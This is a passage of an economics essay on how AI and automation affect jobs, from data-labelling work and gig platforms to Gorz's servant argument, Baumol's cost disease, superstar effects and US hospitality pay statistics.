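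Unpaid waiting lowers effective hourly pay further. Two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, 26 per cent spent more than eight, and only 30 per cent earned anything for that time. A worker paid for 29 hours a week receives 435 dollars, or 15 dollars an hour. If she also waits three hours without pay, she earns about 13.60 dollars an hour, and if she waits eight, she earns about 11.75.

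The workers had little control over their tasks and often saw no opportunity to advance. Eighty-seven per cent said they regularly received tasks they had not had enough training for. More than half thought they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36 per cent thought it would replace their own. These jobs meet every test of a secondary job. However, the respondents were not a random sample, and a union survey is likely to reach people who are unhappy with their work. Some respondents also valued working from home at hours that suited them.

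Some data work pays much more. Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to train AI models, said in October 2025 that it had more than 30,000 contractors, who earned over $85 an hour on average. Ten hours a week of this work gives a lawyer with a practice a good second income, but for a lawyer who cannot find a permanent post, it is well paid but insecure, and there may be less of it as the models improve.

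A worker's contract can affect pay as much as skill does. Varsha Bansal reported in Wired in September 2025 that GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplied specialist raters for Google's AI products, paid raters it employed directly $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through other contractors earned $18 to $22. Both groups used the same tools on the same tasks, so differences in technology can't explain the gap. Bansal also reported that GlobalLogic had just dismissed more than 200 of its raters.

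In content moderation, automation and outsourcing can replace the same team. In 2025 TikTok decided to close a team of about 150 moderators in Berlin and shift their work to AI and outside contractors, and the moderators went on strike. They were employed directly and covered by German dismissal protection. If a contractor's staff now check the cases that the software cannot resolve, some of the work has moved to worse jobs and the rest has been automated.

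Little is known about what jobs data workers move on to. Studies that follow people through their careers use official lists of occupations, in which data labelling has no clear category. The type of work also varies between countries. According to the World Bank's report, online job advertisements for AI-related work in low- and middle-income countries (excluding China) include a higher share of data entry, data analysis and telecommunications jobs than those in rich countries, and a lower share of cloud computing and AI development jobs. In a country with few formal jobs, data entry may still be a step up, as call-centre work has been. Whether it leads to better work depends partly on whether the better-paid AI jobs are in the same country.

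### The World Bank and its critics

The World Bank expects AI to help workers in poorer countries more than it replaces them. *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) estimates that generative AI puts 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 per cent in high-income countries. AI could substantially raise productivity in a similar share of jobs in both groups, at 16.2 and 18.7 per cent respectively. Most people in poorer countries do manual work, which chatbots affect little.

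The Bank's report describes how AI could improve the jobs of people with less training. With software to help read medical images, for example, a lower-level health worker could do screening that now requires a scarce specialist. This could give the health worker more interesting work and perhaps better pay. It could also reduce what employers will pay specialists, although not by much in a country that has hardly any. Few of the 4,200 firms the Bank surveyed in seven countries expected AI to reduce their own workforce.

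The Bank also lists risks, including lost call-centre jobs, greater inequality and fewer chances to learn at work as entry-level hiring falls. Part of its report covers how AI increases the market power of ride-hailing and delivery platforms. A background study it produced with the ILO is more cautious about timing. As Dawn reports, workers in jobs that AI could automate usually have internet access already, so they may feel the pressure quickly. Many of those whom AI could help are not online, so the gains may come later than the losses.

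In *AI Has a Labor Problem* (2026), Lena Simet, an economic justice adviser at Human Rights Watch, responds to the Bank's promise of "more and better jobs". She argues that the experience of platform workers, who find work through apps such as Uber's, gives good reason to doubt that promise unless governments regulate strictly. Human Rights Watch's *AI Already Runs the Gig Economy* (2026) argues that the companies behind these apps use software to control workers as closely as an employer would, then use contracts to avoid an employer's responsibilities. The software sets pay, assigns tasks, rates work and can shut workers out.

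Human Rights Watch's *Algorithms of Exploitation* gives the example of Apraham Orfalian, a 74-year-old in Beirut who started driving for Uber in 2015. Nine years later, a passenger threatened him with a knife and took his car and phone. He had no sick leave or insurance through the platform, and he lived on help from his siblings until he could drive again. Lebanese law requires employers to insure their staff against accidents at work, and the report points out that he might have had a right to compensation if the law had classed him as an employee.

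The case shows how much legal classification matters, since an employee using the same app would have been better protected. But the software also matters, because it makes it practical for a company to control workers it does not employ. A taxi firm that wanted to direct thousands of drivers street by street once needed dispatchers, supervisors and usually a stable workforce. An app can direct that many drivers even if they log on when they like.

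Interviews with workers in ten countries can reveal abuses but not how common they are. A fair comparison also depends on what platform workers would otherwise do. A former bank clerk who delivers meals has probably lost a primary job, whereas a driver who used to find passengers on the street never had sick pay or a pension, and the app may have brought him more customers. The Star's *Online gig work is growing rapidly, but workers lack job protections* (2023), which covers an earlier World Bank study, reports that online gig work matters most to women and young people in poorer countries, who have few other job options. The study estimated that up to 435 million people did such work and that demand for it had grown by 41 per cent between 2016 and early 2023.

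The 435 million figure is an upper estimate, and it does not measure how many people automation has pushed into platform work. An app can expand because people want cheap deliveries, because it attracts people who already worked informally, or because other jobs have disappeared. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Labor Treaty Should Protect All Gig Workers* (2026) cites an ILO estimate that platform work nearly doubled between 2016 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT.

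Governments have begun to change platform workers' contracts without banning the software. Mexico has extended social security and labour protections to some full-time platform workers, and courts in Britain, France, Spain and Italy have recognised rights that companies had disputed. In June 2026 governments entered a final round of talks at the ILO on the first binding global standard for platform work. Human Rights Watch wanted the standard to presume that workers are employees if a company controls them as an employer would, to cover pay for waiting time, and to let workers challenge automated decisions. Companies object that such rules would destroy flexibility. The rules would make platform work more secure and probably better paid, but drivers and couriers would still have few higher jobs to be promoted into.

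## Entertainment and hospitality as a destination

In *Critique of Economic Reason* (1989), the French philosopher André Gorz expected automation to create many jobs saving other people time, such as delivering their meals, and with them a new class of servants. He was responding to two more hopeful Frenchmen. The politician Lionel Stoleru thought the savings from automation would pay for new jobs elsewhere, "if only in leisure activities". The trade union leader Edmond Maire thought cheaper factory goods would leave people with more money for neighbourhood services, which would create millions of jobs.

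Gorz agreed that such jobs would appear but thought most would be bad ones. The argument has five steps:

1. Automation reduces the hours of work that the whole economy needs.
2. The remaining work is unevenly distributed. Some people keep secure, well-paid jobs with long hours, while others lose their jobs or never get one.
3. Prices fall because firms pay fewer wages, and this mainly benefits the people who still earn well.
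4. Those people are short of time, and they can buy an hour of someone else's for less than they earn in an hour.
5. People without good jobs therefore clean, deliver and run errands for them, usually for low pay and with little security.

The fourth step depends on unequal pay. A lawyer who earns 60 an hour after tax can hire a cleaner for 15 an hour, and so gets an hour of free time for a quarter of an hour's work. A cleaner who earns 15 an hour would gain no time by hiring another at the same rate. Hiring a cleaner saves no time overall, because the cleaner spends an hour to save the lawyer an hour. If everyone earned similar wages, few people would buy the service, so in Gorz's view these jobs exist only because of the pay gap.

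Gorz cited British censuses in which domestic and personal servants made up 14 per cent of the working population between 1851 and 1911. He argued that modern servants would be less visible because most would work for service companies that hire them out.

### Services that save time

Many paid services save time overall. If a canteen cook spends four hours making lunch for 50 people who would each have needed 20 minutes to make their own, the cook saves them nearly 17 hours. They would therefore have a reason to buy lunch even if everyone earned the same. Gorz accepted this, and noted that fast-food chains exist to save labour. By this test, much of today's restaurant work is not servants' work, but it is often badly paid, so the test does not separate good jobs from bad ones.

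Gorz also thought paid work outside the home could be liberating. A housewife who takes a job in a school canteen gains a contract, a public role and duties that end with her shift. A cleaner with regular hours and a decent employer has some of the same advantages, though Gorz insisted that working through a company did not change the servile nature of the job.

Another objection is that counting hours ignores what people do with them. If a surgeon hires a cleaner and spends the saved hour operating, patients benefit. Gorz replied that clients are not productive every minute of the day, and that servants could have learned more demanding work. The second reply holds only if such work is available. Gorz wanted to make it available by cutting everyone's paid work to 20 to 30 hours a week.

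The second step of the argument does not fit the US evidence well. Deming, Ong and Summers found that high-paid work grew there while low-paid work declined, which is the opposite of a small elite employing more and more servants.

### The cost disease

Servants also became much more expensive during the twentieth century. In *B is for Baumol & Bowen*, Rushton quotes Agatha Christie recalling that when she was young, she could not imagine being too poor to afford servants or rich enough to afford a car. The usual explanation is the cost disease, which the economists William Baumol and William Bowen described in the 1960s while studying the performing arts.

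Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divides the economy into activities where output per hour keeps rising and activities where it can hardly rise. Live music is in the second group. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour, and audiences would object if the musicians played it faster.

Suppose labour is the only cost, and musicians and lamp makers both start on wages of 20 an hour. Output per hour in the lamp factory rises by 2 per cent a year, and wages in both sectors rise with it.

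| | Start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage in both sectors | 20.00 | 22.08 | 24.38 |
| Lamps made per hour | 10.00 | 11.04 | 12.19 |
| Cost of one lamp | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Cost of one quintet performance | 50.00 | 55.20 | 60.95 |

After ten years the performance costs 22 per cent more, while the lamp costs the same. The musicians also earn 22 per cent more, although they produce no more than before. Performances have become more expensive because musicians' pay has kept up with factory workers' pay, so the cost disease does not imply low pay. If musicians' pay had stayed at 20 an hour, a performance would still cost 50, but they would earn 18 per cent less than factory workers.

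Pay keeps up with other industries because workers can leave. Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease* gives the example of a quartet that has to raise wages or its cellist may take a better-paid job in another industry. But this works only if other industries would hire the cellist. If automation has removed the better jobs that restaurant or theatre staff could move to, their employers have less reason to match pay elsewhere.

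Jobs can pay different amounts even when their wages rise at the same rate. A waiter who starts on 60 per cent of the factory wage stays on 60 per cent if both wages rise by 2 per cent a year. Rushton notes that people weigh wages against working conditions and the effort needed to qualify, so enjoyable work such as acting could pay less indefinitely.

Whether workers move into performing depends on how audiences respond to the higher price of performances. Suppose 100 workers start out evenly divided between playing music and making lamps. If people still want the same ratio of performances to lamps, about 55 of the workers must be musicians after ten years. If people keep spending half their money on each, the split stays even. If they cut back on performances more sharply than that, musicians lose their jobs. Baumol expected some theatres and fine restaurants to survive only as luxuries,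 and amateurs to take over part of the work. At Rushton's high school in Canada, professional bands played at dances several times a year, but disc jockeys soon replaced them.

### Superstars

A disc jockey can replace a band because a recording can serve any number of listeners. In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen argued that technologies of this kind concentrate income among the best performers. Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, uses a version of the model in which each theatre hires one performer:

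revenue = p × (s × t)^(1/γ)

Here p is the price, s is the size of the theatre, t is the performer's talent, and γ measures how hard it is to serve a larger audience.

Suppose the best singer is 10 per cent more talented than the second best. The largest theatre, which is twice the size of the next, hires her because it gains most from talent. If γ is 2, she brings in about 48 per cent more revenue than her rival. If new technology lowers γ to 1, she brings in 120 per cent more, although neither singer has improved. If performers receive a fixed share of revenue, the gap in their pay grows just as much.

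A performer on a streaming platform can entertain a million more viewers without working any longer, but even the best waiter in town may only be able to look after 20 customers at a time. The next 20 need another waiter, so doubling the demand for restaurant meals roughly doubles the number of jobs. When people become richer and spend more on leisure, they therefore create many jobs in restaurants, but much of what they spend on recorded entertainment may go to performers who are already successful.

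Koenig tested Rosen's theory on American entertainers during the spread of television. Successful entertainers had typically played to a few hundred people at a time, and television multiplied their audiences. Early stations had to film close to their antennas, and a government plan determined when each area got a station, so Koenig could compare areas with and without one.

When a television station opened, the share of local entertainers with incomes in the national top 1 per cent doubled. The share in mid-paid jobs fell, and the total number of jobs for entertainers fell by about 13 per cent. Areas that were next in line for a station when regulators stopped issuing licences in 1948 showed no such change, which suggests that television was the cause. The local effect disappeared after the videotape recorder arrived in 1956, because stations could then show recordings made elsewhere.

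Television brought entertainment to far more people but reduced the number employed in providing it. AI could have a similar effect if it supplies background music, illustrations or minor acting parts that now provide mid-paid work. The extra income might also go to the company that owns the system rather than to a human star. In that case, entertainment would be a poor option for displaced office workers.

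### Jobs and pay in 2026

Most jobs in American leisure and hospitality involve serving food or looking after guests. The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' pages on *Leisure and Hospitality* and its two parts, *Accommodation and Food Services* and *Arts, Entertainment, and Recreation*.

| | Hotels and restaurants | Arts, entertainment and recreation | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
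| Jobs, 2026 | 14.30 million (October) | 2.69 million (June) | 16.96 million (October) |
| Average hourly pay, 2026 | $22.66 (September) | $30.27 (May) | $23.90 (October) |
| Average weekly hours, same month as pay | 25.8 | 23.0 | 25.5 |
| Hourly pay × weekly hours | $585 | $696 | $609 |
| Union members, 2025 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 3.0% |

Average private-sector pay was 38 dollars an hour in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the average working week was 34.2 hours in December 2025. That comes to about 1,300 dollars a week, more than twice the figure for leisure and hospitality. Longer hours would close only part of the gap, because the average leisure and hospitality job would pay about 820 dollars for a 34.2-hour week.

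Pay varies widely between occupations:

| Occupation, 2025 | Employees in the sector | Median hourly pay | Mean hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-food and counter staff | 3,367,000 | $14.81 | $15.28 |
| Waiters | 2,087,000 | $16.94 | $19.32 |
| Restaurant cooks | 1,312,000 | $17.93 | $18.56 |
| Amusement and recreation attendants | 298,000 | $15.00 | $15.41 |
| Fitness trainers | 219,000 | $23.09 | $25.85 |
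| Actors | 26,000 | $22.75 | $36.03 |
| Musicians and singers | 22,000 | $50.22 | $63.74 |

The median wage for all American occupations was 24.51 dollars an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The low-pay threshold, two-thirds of the median, is 16.34 dollars. The typical counter worker or amusement attendant is therefore low-paid, while the typical waiter or cook earns slightly more than that.

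Actors' mean pay is 58 per cent higher than their median, compared with 14 per cent for waiters. Rosen's model would predict this, because a few very high earners raise the mean without affecting the median. The musicians' high median is an hourly rate, so it does not reflect how much work they get. A musician with ten paid hours a week at that rate earns about 500 dollars, less than a cook earns in 30 hours. The survey also leaves out the self-employed, including many musicians and anyone who makes a living from their own online videos.

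By most measures, jobs in the sector are closer to secondary than to primary ones. In 2026, only 37 per cent of private-sector workers in leisure and hospitality had access to health insurance through their employer, and 45 per cent had paid holidays. About 1.26 million workers left or lost their jobs in September 2026, or 7.4 per cent of all jobs in the sector. The end of summer work probably raised the September rate, but the rate was already 5.9 per cent in July.

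QualityInfo's *Employee Tenure (Still) Averages Four Years* reports that food preparation and serving workers had been with their employer for a median of two years. The private-sector median was 3.5 years in January 2024. Part of the difference is due to age, because workers in leisure and hospitality tend to be younger than those in the industries with the longest tenures, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median tenure with current employer was 3.5 years in private sector* (2025). Leaving a café job after a year may suit a student's plans but disappoint a laid-off bookkeeper who hoped to stay.

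Recent pay figures give mixed support to Baumol's assumption that wages keep up. Between 2022 and 2025, output per hour in leisure and hospitality fell by about 6 per cent, yet full-time workers' median weekly pay rose by 13 per cent before inflation, from 707 to 802 dollars. This fits the pattern he described, although the years after the pandemic were unusual. But wages and salaries in the sector rose by only 2.2 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while average hourly earnings across the private sector rose by 3.1 per cent in the year to October. The two measures differ somewhat, and one slow year is too little to establish a trend.

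### Room for displaced workers

The sector has almost stopped growing. Over the four quarters to March 2026, expanding and newly opened workplaces added 5.49 million jobs, while shrinking and closing ones cut 5.44 million. The net gain of about 50,000 was 0.3 per cent of the sector's employment. Many displaced workers could still move into the sector, because its employers hire about a million people a month, nearly all to replace others who have left. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 2.6 million openings a year in food preparation and serving occupations alone. If former clerks filled a tenth of those openings, 260,000 could enter the work each year without total employment changing.

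Official figures do not record what new staff did before, so they cannot show whether displaced workers are moving into entertainment and hospitality. The clearest sign of movement into restaurants is among recent graduates in subjects exposed to AI, but they had not yet started careers from which they could be displaced. Studies that follow laid-off workers have more often found them in jobs similar to their old ones.

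Very few displaced workers could become performers. The arts, entertainment and recreation sector employs about 47,000 actors, musicians and singers, although others are self-employed or work in industries such as film. Around 3.3 million Americans lost long-held jobs between 2023 and 2025. If the sector doubled its number of performers and filled the new jobs only with these displaced workers, it would hire fewer than 1.5 per cent of them. A displaced worker who finds a job at a concert hall is much more likely to sell drinks or check tickets than to perform.
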